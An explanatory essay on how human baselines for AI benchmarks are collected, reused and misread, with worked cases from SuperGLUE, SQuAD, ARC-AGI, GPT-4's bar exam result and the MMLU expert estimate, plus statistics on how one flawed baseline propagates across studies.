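# Measuring AI progress against earlier human judgments: why baselines go wrong and how to check them

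## What is a human baseline, and why is an old one reused?

Researchers usually measure an AI system with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks plus a rule for scoring the answers. A score means little by itself, so they often compare it with a result that people achieved, called the human baseline.

Suppose a research group publishes 500 multiple-choice questions about photographs in 2024 and reports that people answered 80% correctly. In 2026 a new model scores 82%, and its developer announces that AI has passed human level on the test. Nobody tested people in 2026, so the claim relies on the 2024 score. The two-point gap is meaningful only if five things match: the items, the scoring rule, the time and tools allowed, the group of people, and the date.

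### What has to match

The model and the people need to answer the same questions in the same form, because even small changes in form can affect scores substantially. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave people and 20 vision-language models (models that take in both images and text) questions from ten existing image benchmarks. It tested 192 of these questions both with two answer options and with all the original options. With all the original options, scores were 16 to 21 points lower for people and 18 to 26 points lower for the models.

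The scoring rule can distort the comparison just as much. Questions in MMVP, one of the ten benchmarks, come in pairs, and a pair earns credit only when both answers are right. People who get 80% of single questions right would get only 64% of pairs right (0.8 × 0.8) if their errors were independent.

A human baseline also depends on how much time people have. Each participant in *HumanVQA* answered questions under four viewing conditions. They averaged 66.9% when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and learned the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of the same 20 models, thirteen beat people under the hurried conditions and six beat them under the relaxed ones.

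The tools allowed vary just as widely. The human solvers in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of questions that are easy for people, had pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, but no calculator or copy-paste. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build working AI agents, let its human participants use an AI coding assistant. Both papers call the result a human baseline, but the second is a baseline for a person plus an AI.

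Whether a model scores above the human baseline can depend on which people took the test. In *LabOPBench* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory decisions, undergraduates averaged 31.0% on 100 organic-synthesis questions and PhD-level participants averaged 45.9%. The best model scored 43.7%, which is above the undergraduate average but below the PhD-level one.

Researchers disagree about which people an AI system should be compared with. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, instead times people with relevant expertise. METR's David Rein argued in episode *47* of the podcast AXRP (2026) that a random person off the street would never do these tasks in real life. A representative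 sample helps show where a system stands among people in general, while an expert sample helps show what work it could take on. Much of the field uses neither, and Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that researchers mostly sample whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers.

The invented comparison fails outright on date, because the human score is two years older than the model's. In that time the questions may have leaked into the new model's training data, the test's maintainers may have corrected some of them, and people who fit the same description may have become better or worse at answering them. A reader can't detect any of these changes from the two percentages alone.

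Researchers disagree about whether people and models should be tested under identical conditions. Burnell and colleagues want both to have the same instructions, response format and tools. The entry on model evaluation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) describes an opposing view, that tests should be adapted to the different ways people and models work. Even on that view, readers need to know how the conditions differed, and they usually can't find out. Kang and colleagues audited the reports that introduced 101 image benchmarks. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for its human participants.

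### Scores, reference answers and ratings

Human baselines come in three kinds.

- A human performance score is the share of test items that a stated group of people got right under stated conditions. The invented 80% is one.
- Reference answers are labels, translations or pieces of work that people made, against which someone grades the AI's output. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional work such as banking and law, 256 experts took part in writing tasks and in checking the reference answers and the grading rubrics.
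- Ratings or votes are people's judgments of quality or of some other property. For *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), people marked the answers of 17 models to 236 questions about literature and language on a scale from 0 to 2.

Reference answers are the easiest kind of human baseline to overlook, because no line on the chart is marked "human". The human contribution is in the grading, and a system can lose marks for giving a better answer than the reference. *APEX-Agents* reports that new experts redid 20% of the tasks from scratch, which revealed a minor fault in the prompt, rubric or metadata in 10% of tasks.

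People can also rate things other than AI output. Psychologists have long asked people to rate words on qualities such as concreteness, and researchers now check whether a model's ratings agree with the human ones. *Machine individuality* (2026) compares models with published human ratings, including ratings of concreteness for up to 37,056 words.

### Reproducibility, validity and waves

A measurement is reproducible if repeating it, with the same participants or new ones, gives the same result within the expected error. In the invented test, part of that error comes from the choice of questions. If the 500 questions are a random draw from a larger pool, a score near 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 3.5 points either way. A second group's score of 78% on a fresh draw of questions would be consistent with the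 first result, and a two-point lead for a model is also well within that range.

Kang and colleagues measured a human score of 87.5% on the Winoground benchmark, close to the published 89.5%. On V\*, their best condition gave 60.6%, far below the published 98.95%. They used 96 sampled items with two options each, and they suspect that small details in large images were invisible on a fixed-size screen. Their result therefore doesn't prove the published V\* score wrong, but it does mean that the score depends on how the images were shown.

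A test is valid if it measures the ability it is named after, and even a perfectly reproducible score can fail to do this. In *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), AI agents took psychology experiments through a web browser. In one experiment, dots drift across the screen for two seconds and the participant reports their direction. The agents received one still screenshot per step, and no single frame contains the motion, so they took a different test from the people who watched the dots move. An agent could repeat the experiment a hundred times and get the same score each time, but the score would not measure how well it perceives motion.

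A wave is one dated round of data collection, with its own participants, test version and AI systems. In the invented case, the people belong to a 2024 wave and the model to a 2026 wave. Researchers collect a concurrent baseline in the same wave as the AI results and under the same conditions.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built a concurrent baseline for a test of how well a researcher chooses and interprets experiments. They recruited 24 human experts and gave them the same budget as the models, 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip within 120 hours of clock time. The same AI programmer, Claude Opus 4.8, carried out the experiments for both groups.

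A frozen model is a version of a model that does not change, so researchers can test it again later. Companies often update the model behind a product name, so a dated version is more useful for retesting than the name alone. People cannot be frozen this way because they learn, forget and pick up new tools.

### Why researchers reuse old baselines

The most obvious reason to reuse a human baseline is that a new one is expensive. In *TasteVal*, an expert's run cost $9,123 on average, counting salary and computing, compared with $282 for the best model. If each of the 24 experts did one run, the human runs cost roughly $219,000 in total. Many attempts also yield nothing usable. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR took its human times from an earlier project in which paid professionals had made about 460 attempts, of which 286 remained after screening.

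Cost is a weaker excuse for reusing an old baseline when the questions are short. *Humanity's First Exam* collected 1,260 human answers at a median of about a minute and a half per question, which suggests about 30 hours of solving, plus the reviewing. Evaluators who do test people sometimes shorten the test to save money, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard. The human result is then harder to compare with the model's.

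A better reason to reuse an old baseline is to keep a fixed point of comparison. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where surveyors cut a mark into a surface and measured elevations from it. METR applies the idea to AI in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, recording how long skilled people take over each task and then finding the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. One set of human times puts models from 2019 to 2026 on a single scale, and re-timing people for every new model would make the trend harder to see. McCaslin and colleagues add that comparing models only with other recent models has a ratcheting effect, because each new system looks unremarkable beside the last.

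That argument holds as long as the line still means what it meant at the start. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Romero and colleagues observe that a human baseline is not much use once someone modifies the benchmark or replaces it with a harder one. Yet new charts still include old lines, such as the human scores for SuperGLUE (a set of language tests) and OSWorld (a test of computer use). Some lines were never based on a measurement. A chart in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets two of its human baselines at 100% because people routinely do the tasks.

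Lack of credit probably also discourages researchers from collecting new baselines. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 studies of problems with benchmarks. They trace poor documentation partly to the low status of work on datasets in machine learning, where building models brings more prestige. They also cite a finding that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. Measuring people again probably earns even less credit than other work on datasets, because a study that goes well would only confirm the existing number.

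Reusing a baseline can be sensible. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), a study of AI ratings of metaphors, needed no new participants because human ratings from seven earlier studies were already online, and the author shared the data directly for an eighth, from 2017. *CogArena* uses borrowed baselines, meaning baselines from earlier studies whose test or conditions differ from those the AI gets. Fernandez and colleagues computed 24 of their 31 accuracy baselines from the original participants' data and listed the known differences for each task. They still plan to replace all the borrowed baselines with results from people tested on their own platform.

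### Too high and too low

Suppose people finally take the 2026 version of the invented test, with the same scoring and time limit as the model. If they score 86%, the old baseline of 80% was too low and exaggerated AI progress. The model trails people by four points, and the announcement reported spurious progress, meaning a gain that came from the reference and not from the system. If they score 74%, the old baseline was too high and hid progress. The model leads by eight points, and a 2025 model recorded as below human level at 77% had already passed it.

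A human baseline can be too low because the people tested didn't care much about the test and did badly on it. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this leads evaluators to overstate how dangerous a model is. A baseline can also be too low if the AI takes an easier version of the test than people did. One of the memory tasks in *CogArena* uses simple generated shapes in place of the original study's photographs. The shapes are probably easier to tell apart, so Fernandez and colleagues call the AI scores on that task optimistic.

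The size of the effect depends on what is calculated from the baseline. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a variant of METR's measure based on where the AI and human curves cross. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks, the horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 drops to 35.9 minutes. The post's estimated date for human-level performance moves much less, from early to late 2026.

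The human baseline in *Humanity's First Exam*, by contrast, is probably too high. Four people tried each of 315 questions, and 80.3% of their answers were correct. The makers then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved. On the 136 questions in the final benchmark, the same people's accuracy was 90.8%. Some of that rise is legitimate, since unclear questions were dropped too. But the rule guaranteed that at least 75% of the original answers to each remaining question were correct, whether the question was easy or the four people who solved it were lucky. A new group would likely do slightly worse on the same 136 questions.

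## How accurate is a human baseline when it is first published?

A human baseline can be wrong when it is first published, even before the test or the people change. The people may have answered too few items or had little reason to try. The researchers may have merged several people's answers into one score, or picked a comparison group that makes the AI look better than it is. Some of these errors make the baseline too high, and others make it too low.

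### SuperGLUE and SQuAD

SuperGLUE, published in 2019, is a set of ten tasks that test the understanding of English. SQuAD is a reading test in which the answer is a stretch of text from a Wikipedia article. By 2023, several systems ranked above people on both leaderboards. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) re-examined how the benchmark makers had obtained the human scores. Those systems are now obsolete, but the makers of a new benchmark could easily repeat the same mistakes in measuring human performance.

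The SuperGLUE scores below are percentages or similar scores out of 100. "Best system" means the highest score among the five leading systems.

| Task | Items people answered | How answers became one score | Hourly pay | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 100 | majority of 5 | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| CB (is the speaker committed to a claim?) | 100 | majority of 5 | $23.75 | 95.8 | 98.6 |
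| COPA (likelier cause or effect) | 100 | majority of 5 | $23.75 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 100 | majority of 5 | $23.75 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| AX-b (mixed diagnostic items) | 100 | majority of 5 | $23.75 | 76.6 | 72.9 |
| AX-g (pronouns and gender) | 100 | majority of 5 | $23.75 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 500 | majority of 5 | $17.00 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
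| MultiRC (reading across sentences) | 166 | majority of 4 | not stated | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| WiC (same word, same meaning?) | 300 | average of 4 people | not stated | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| ReCoRD (reading with common sense) | not stated | not stated | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |

Systems lead on six of the ten tasks, but on most of them the systems answered every item while people answered only a sample, which for BoolQ was 3% of the test set. A score of 89.0% on 100 items has a standard error of √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100), or 3.1 points. That gives a 95% margin of error of about six points either way, which is larger than the best system's 3.4-point lead on BoolQ. A small random sample makes the baseline imprecise but doesn't bias it. The imprecision carries over to every later study that reuses the number.

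Even the perfect human score on COPA is uncertain, because it comes from a sample of 100 items. People who get all 100 right might still get nearly 3% of the full set wrong, which would put them below the best system.

A baseline set by majority vote is usually higher than a typical person's score. Suppose five people each answer 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Their majority vote will be right 94% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the 93.6% on RTE could have come from people who each scored about 79%. People tend to make errors on the same hard items, so voting probably helped less than that, but we can't tell how much from the published number. The 80% baseline for WiC is an average of four people's scores, so it does describe a typical participant. SuperGLUE's overall human score mixes majority-vote scores with averages of individual scores.

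Selection also raised some of the human scores in the table above what a typical worker would get. For the six tasks with 100 items, workers first did a training round, and only those who scored at or above the median took the real test. This is a sensible way to remove people who click at random.

Low pay may have had the opposite effect. Declerck and colleagues suspect that pay of $3.60 an hour helps explain why people trailed so far on ReCoRD, and that poor pay could also explain the human score of 81.8 on MultiRC, where the rate is unknown. This is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it, because people paid $23.75 an hour also trailed on BoolQ, and nobody gave the same items to workers at two rates of pay.

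Errors in the answer key are a better-documented reason why a baseline may be too low. One MultiRC question asks what factors cause changes in the motion of an object. The key marks "mass of the object" as true and "the object's mass" as false, so a person who answers consistently will get one of the two wrong. A system trained on similar data can learn patterns in how the annotators labelled answers, and may match the key without good evidence for its answer.

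For SQuAD1.1, the makers collected at least three answers per question, treated one worker's answer as the human attempt, and graded it against the others. Different stretches of text can answer a question equally well, so a worker who included one extra word could fail to match. Declerck and colleagues think this probably made the baseline too low. The workers were also rushed, as they were paid $9 an hour and advised to finish five questions in two minutes. For SQuAD2.0, the makers collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took the majority answer. Workers had about a minute per question.

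Counting only exact matches, the best systems led people by 8.3 points on SQuAD1.1 and by 4.1 points on SQuAD2.0. SQuAD2.0 used a better procedure for measuring human performance, but it also added questions with no answer in the text, which changed the task for both people and systems. Comparing the two gaps therefore can't show how much the procedure mattered.

Declerck and colleagues conclude that nobody had real evidence that these systems were superhuman, and that nobody could claim they were not. That seems to me a correct reading of the table.

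 No one measured how large any of these effects was, so they can't be subtracted from the scores afterwards.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In its first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. AI systems get two attempts.

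The early human scores for version 1 of ARC-AGI came from two people, who got 97% and 98% on the private evaluation tasks. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *ARC-AGI-2* that version 1 never had an official human baseline collected under consistent conditions for the hidden tasks. Baselines from so few people are not unusual. The best-known human error rate on ImageNet, a photo-recognition benchmark, came mainly from one person.

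Crowdworkers did far worse than the two testers. For *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 people online and gave each a handful of the 800 public tasks. On the public evaluation set, people solved an average of 60.2% of tasks within two attempts and 64.2% within three. The true gap is probably wider, because the two testers worked on the private tasks, which AI scores suggest are harder than the public ones.

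Some of the crowdworkers' low score may reflect low effort. They earned $10 plus a possible $1 bonus, and 242 of the 946 people in the evaluation phase left before finishing. LeGris and colleagues calculated that the two-attempt average would be 52.4% if the dropouts had failed everything they skipped, and 65.4% if they had solved it all. Even the higher figure is more than 30 points below the two testers' scores, so dropping out can't explain the gap.

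The study also corrected an earlier baseline that was too high. That baseline, 83.8%, was based on only 40 of the 400 training tasks. People averaged 76.2% on all 400.

In March 2025 ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the benchmark, launched version 2 with a table of scores. The table listed a "human panel (at least 2 humans)" at 98% on version 1 and 100% on version 2, and an average human at 64.2% on version 1 and 60% on version 2. According to a note under the table, all scores allow two attempts. But 64.2% is the crowdworkers' average after three attempts, which is four points higher than their average after two.

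The 100% is a combined score, not any one person's. ARC Prize kept a task only if at least two people had solved it, so the score had to be 100%. Chollet and colleagues give a slightly looser rule, under which two people had to solve at least one part of the task within two attempts. About a third of the tasks they tested had more than one part. The Decoder, a news site, reported that "a panel of 10 experts reached 100 percent", but the participants were members of the public, and no panel took the whole test.

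*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on LessWrong, works out the average person's score from a chart in the technical report. An average of about 4.8 people solved each of the 120 tasks used for the AI leaderboard, and 9 or 10 people tried each task. The average score is therefore 53% if nine people tried each task and 48% if ten did.

The technical report gives higher numbers. People solved 62% of the grids they attempted across all candidate tasks. On the tasks selected, they solved 66% of grids, or 75% when Chollet and colleagues averaged by task. These figures are compatible with the forum estimate because they appear to include the public training tasks, where the makers put the puzzles most people solved easily. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) repeats the 75% as if it described ARC-AGI-2 tasks in general.

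ARC Prize's 60% figure is harder to dismiss, because ARC Prize attributes that score to the leaderboard tasks in the note under its table. The two estimates agree if only eight people tried each task on average (4.8 / 8 = 60%), which is within the technical report's range of 2 to 10 people per task. The launch table also came out before the last testing session, so it may be based on different data. ARC Prize has released the human test data, which should allow a direct count. Until someone publishes one, "roughly half to 60%" is a fair summary.

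Even that range depends on how the testing worked. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved task on top of a fee of $115 to $150. As the forum post points out, they could earn the most by skipping hard puzzles, and any puzzle that stayed on screen for more than five seconds counted as an attempt. The average therefore understates what people can do when they persist.

Keeping only the puzzles that at least two people had solved pushes the average the other way, upward. If nine people try a puzzle that only one person in nine would solve, there is a 26% chance that two or more succeed and the puzzle is kept. Its recorded solve rate will then be at least 22%, twice the true rate.

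ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a web summary of the technical report, explains that the foundation chose "two people in two attempts or less" to make sure humans could solve each task. According to the launch post, the two attempts match the rule for AI and allow for puzzles that are ambiguous, sometimes on purpose. The rule is a reasonable check that tasks are solvable, because one success might be a lucky guess and a second makes it more likely that the puzzle has a findable answer. It becomes a problem when the 100% human score appears on a leaderboard beside the score of a single AI system.

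AI scores have since risen well past the human average. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams scored above 85% on version 2's private tasks in the results of 4 December 2026. The top score was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The best score on version 1 had passed 96% by March 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games without instructions and scores players on how few actions they need. ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard software (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*), while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9%. Faisal reports 100% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with a special adapter.

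The human data for version 3 are easier to check. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans and lists the results for 25 public games. These add up to 342 plays, and players solved the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another.

Published human completion times vary as much as human scores. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the average time for a person to solve a task as about 30 seconds for version 1 and about 300 seconds (five minutes) for version 2. But the crowdworkers averaged more than four minutes per attempt on version 1's training tasks, and the median for a solved task in the version 2 study was 2.2 minutes. Version 2 takes people about ten times as long as version 1 by the first pair of figures, but less time by the second.

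### GPT-4 and the bar exam

A human baseline can also be misleading when every score behind it is correct. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The score was 298 out of 400. The Uniform Bar Exam has no official percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for the top 10% figure.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that GPT-4's score is at roughly the 90th percentile on a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July. The median February score was about 264 on the Uniform Bar Exam's scale, compared with 282 in July. Martínez then compared the same GPT-4 score with those of other groups.

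| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The February and July rows come from Illinois charts. Martínez had to estimate the others because no one publishes the distribution of first-time scores. He assumed a bell curve with a mean of 287.6 and worked out its spread from New York's pass rate. To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, he removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark.

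His abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile among those who passed, but his table and results put it at the 45th. The 45th looks right, because on his assumptions about 30% of first-time takers score below the passing mark of 270 and 62% score below GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore beats (62 − 30) / 70, or about 46%, of those who passed.

The weaker comparison group made the baseline too low and exaggerated GPT-4's standing. It also exaggerated progress between models, though by less. OpenAI's figures showed a gain of 80 percentile points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Compared with first-time takers, Martínez puts GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 at about the 62nd, a gain of 60 points.

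Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice result almost exactly, with 75.6% of questions right against the original 75.7%. The essay score is more doubtful, because the original researchers graded the essays themselves, without the official rubric or the training that bar examiners get. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* estimates that an essay score nine points lower would drop GPT-4 to the 24th percentile of first-time takers. A modest grading error could therefore matter more than the choice between July takers and first-timers.

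VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the original test rejected Martínez's conclusion. They have a strong case on the narrower claim that GPT-4 passed, since its score of 298 is 28 points above the usual pass mark. The scores of people who passed are also an imperfect measure of lawyers' ability, because candidates gain little from scoring far above the pass mark and many may not try to.

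### What "human level" can mean

A claim that AI has reached human level might refer to the average person, an expert, the best of a panel or a majority vote, and the choice can change the conclusion. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on version 1 of ARC-AGI with less computing and 88% with more. Both scores were between the crowdworkers' 60.2% and the two testers' 97% and 98%. Chollet and colleagues wrote that o3 had passed the "nominal human baseline", but even its higher score was about ten points below the testers' scores.

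When the standard is the average person, small details can decide whether AI is judged to have passed it. The LessWrong post said AI had passed the human baseline on version 2 when GPT-5.2 reached 52.9%. That score is about equal to the post's own upper estimate for people and seven points below ARC Prize's 60%.

An expert standard is usually higher, but how high depends on who counts as an expert. On the bar exam, GPT-4 scored above the median first-time candidate and slightly below the median candidate who passed. On the essays, which are closer to lawyers' actual work, it scored below the median of both groups. Computer chess had a much clearer standard because IBM's Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Declerck and colleagues complain that language researchers often treated "the human baseline" as a settled level without saying whose it was.

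The best-of-panel standard rises with the size of the panel. If each person independently has an even chance of solving a puzzle, a panel of ten has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of including someone who solves it. In the crowdworker study, the average person solved 60.2% of evaluation tasks in two attempts, but 97.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the roughly ten people who tried them.

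Pooling raises AI scores too. In the first ARC competition, in 2020, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, while all the entries together solved 49%. A pooled human score is therefore too high a baseline for a single AI system, unless the question is only whether any person can do the task.

A majority vote can raise or lower a human baseline. It raises the score on questions that most people get right. But on a yes/no question that only 40% of people get right, a majority vote among five independent people is right 32% of the time. A benchmark full of trick questions could therefore have a majority-vote baseline lower than the average person's score.

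ARC Prize has already changed the human standard for version 3. It first compared each player's number of actions with those of the second-best human on that level, then switched to the median player, partly because one lucky early choice could decide whose result became the standard. Scores rose by only about half a point. A perfect score still requires a system to finish every level of every game, so a system loses points if it fails to finish one public game that 10 of the 12 people tested did not finish either.

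## How does one wrong baseline affect the studies that follow?

Once a benchmark's makers publish a human score, later researchers usually subtract it from their own model's score and report the difference. Ten papers about ten models then share a single measurement of people. Any error in that measurement carries over into all ten results, even though the papers can look like separate comparisons of AI with people.

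### Why more studies don't help

Call the published human score H and the score of model i Mᵢ. Study i reports the gap Mᵢ − H. Each score misses its true value by some chance error, with variance sₕ² for the people and sₘ² for a model. If these errors are independent, the error in one gap has variance sₕ² + sₘ². Two studies that use the same H have the human part of the error in common, so their errors correlate at

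sₕ² / (sₕ² + sₘ²).

Averaging the gaps from k studies shrinks only the models' part. The variance of the average is

sₕ² + sₘ² / k,

which never falls below sₕ², however many models researchers test.

Suppose two studies each compare a model with the same human baseline. People answered 100 items, each model answered 3,000, and all of them would get 80% right in the long run. The standard error is 4 points for the people (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100)) and about 0.7 points for each model. The errors in the two studies' estimates of the gap between AI and people then have a correlation of 16 / (16 + 0.53), or about 0.97, so the second study adds almost no new information about that gap.

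Suppose the human score came out four points low by chance, at 76%. A score that low or lower would occur about 19% of the time. Ten models exactly at human level would then all appear about four points above people. A reader would see ten leads, each several times larger than the model's own standard error, and could easily mistake them for ten confirmations that the models outperform people.

The table shows how far off the average gap is likely to be under different arrangements.

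| Arrangement | Standard error of the average gap |
|---|---|
| One study, people tested on 100 items | 4.1 points |
| Ten studies sharing one human score from 100 items | 4.0 points |
| Ten studies, each with its own human score from 100 items | 1.3 points |
| Ten studies sharing one human score from 1,000 items | 1.3 points |

The last two rows match because both use 1,000 human answers. Sharing a baseline therefore doesn't add chance error if the baseline is large enough. But if the method was flawed, for example because a majority vote raised the human score or poor pay lowered it, testing the same people on more items would only measure the wrong number more precisely. Ten teams that recruited and paid people in their own ways would get different scores, which would warn readers of a problem.

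These figures assume that each person and model gets an independent random sample of items. In practice, models usually answer the same test set. If that set suits models, all their scores rise and their errors correlate even more strongly. If the people's 100 items come from the models' 3,000, an unusually hard item lowers both scores, so a little of the error cancels in the comparison. The figures also leave out chance differences in who took part, which matter when a baseline comes from a handful of people.

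Medical researchers know this problem from trials that compare several treatments with one control group. *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control* (Kudenchuk and Hallstrom, 2008) gives the correlation between two such comparisons as 1 / (1 + k), where k is the size of the control group relative to each treatment group. With 100 human items and 3,000 model items, k is 1/30 and the formula gives the same 0.97.

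Kudenchuk and Hallstrom examined a heart-failure trial that compared a drug and an implanted defibrillator with a single placebo group. Overall, the defibrillator cut deaths by 23% and the drug had no significant effect. Across seven subgroups of patients, the two treatments' results had a correlation of 0.92, where about 0.55 was expected. Among patients with more severe symptoms, the defibrillator appeared useless and the drug harmful. Kudenchuk and Hallstrom think the most likely explanation is chance variation in the placebo group. Their evidence is suggestive (p = 0.052), and they had no access to individual patients' data. But when they compared the two treatments directly, without the placebo group, the difference between milder and more severe cases was no longer significant.

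A wrong human baseline changes the date at which AI appears to reach human performance, but not the ranking of models or the slope of a trend, because the difference between two models' scores doesn't depend on the baseline. If the best score rises by 15 points a year, a baseline that is four points off moves that date by about three months. If progress has slowed to two points a year, the same error moves it by two years.

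### The first model past the line

Announcements that AI has reached human level usually concern the first model to score above the baseline. That choice is biased because many developers test many models, often with several prompts each, and the highest result makes the news. Suppose twenty models each have a true score one point below the published human score, and each is tested on its own random sample of 3,000 items. The chance that at least one scores above the human score is more than 80%.

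Among twenty models of equal ability, the top scorer would on average score about 1.4 points above its true level. This bias is small compared with a four-point error in the human score, but it always favours the model. Retesting the winning model on new questions would remove the bias, since its luck on the first test wouldn't carry over.

Selection also occurs across benchmarks. Models tend to pass a human score sooner if it is too low. Benchmarks with baselines that are too low will therefore be overrepresented among the first on which AI appears to beat people, even if errors across all benchmarks balance out.

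Small leads are a problem in comparisons between models too. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public leaderboards and checked whether the model with the better average also had a meaningfully large lead, won on most tasks and stayed ahead when a few datasets were removed. In more than half of the comparisons among top models, the model with the better average failed at least one of these tests.

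### Where MMLU's expert score came from

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Charts and news reports usually give its human score as 89.8%, although no group of experts took the test to produce that number.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, reported a result for people without special training. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 34.5%, where guessing would give 25%. For experts, the researchers used the accuracy of candidates at the 95th percentile on the real exams behind the questions. On the US medical licensing exams, for example, that was about 87%. Where they could find no such figure, they made "an educated guess". Their overall estimate for experts was approximately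 89.8%.

The expert estimate was good enough in 2020. The best system tested scored 48.9%, so an error of five points in the estimate would not have changed any conclusion. The paper also called it an estimate. It became a problem when models' scores got close to it, because nobody knows its margin of error, and the formulas above can't be used without one.

It isn't clear whether 89.8% is too high or too low. The estimate uses 95th-percentile exam scores, but no single person is in the top 5% in law, medicine and physics at once. Experts taking MMLU would also lose marks to mistakes in its answer key, which didn't affect the exam candidates. Both points suggest that a real expert would score lower. But many of the questions came from free practice material, which may be easier than the exams themselves, so an expert might score higher. The guesses used in the estimate could be wrong in either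 direction.

Google announced in December 2023 that its model Gemini Ultra had scored above the human baseline of 89.8%. According to the technical report, *Gemini* (2023), the model scored 90.04%, a lead of 0.24 points. On a test of 14,079 questions, that is about 34 questions, or roughly one standard error of the model's score. The lead would be inconclusive even if the baseline were exactly right.

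It also depended on how Google asked the questions. The model wrote out 32 lines of reasoning for each question. If enough of them reached the same answer, that answer counted. Otherwise, the model answered once without written reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement using a separate set of validation questions, which is normal practice. With the more usual method of putting five solved examples in the prompt, *Gemini* reports 83.7%. That is six points below the expert estimate and also below the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 87.29% when Google tested it with the 32-sample method.

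Gemini Ultra's 90.04% was the best result from several ways of running the model, and it was compared with an estimated score for experts who had not taken the test. A small change in that estimate would have changed which model was the first to beat it. If the estimate had been 86%, GPT-4 would have been first, about nine months earlier, and if it had been 91%, Gemini Ultra would have fallen short.

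### From an estimate to a headline

The wording changed as the figure spread. *Gemini* still attributes it to the benchmark's makers, who had "gauged" expert performance at 89.8%. In the launch announcement, *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis call Gemini Ultra "the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU". A Google product page, *Introducing Gemini 1.5*, lists 89.8% beside the models' scores with the label "Human expert (MMLU)". The page does have a footnote, which explains that the earlier models' scores came from different prompting techniques. The technology site New Atlas repeated the comparison and added, "That's experts, not the average human."

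Later accounts also dropped the word "expert". The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, called Gemini Ultra the first language model to reach "human-level performance" on MMLU. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in its summary of the survey, compared the model's 90.0% with "the human baseline of 89.8%", and the news site DailyAI (2024) wrote that "the human baseline score on the MMLU is 89.8%". The only people known to have taken the test for the original paper had scored 34.5%. None of these writers invented anything, but someone reading only these later accounts would naturally assume that people had taken the test and got 89.8% right.

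The AI Index also uses the figure in its best-known chart, which compares many benchmarks on one scale. Each point is the best model's score that year divided by the human baseline, so human level is always 100%. Gemini Ultra's result becomes 90.04 / 89.8, or 100.3%. If the expert estimate were four points too low or too high, the correct value would be 96% or 105%, respectively.

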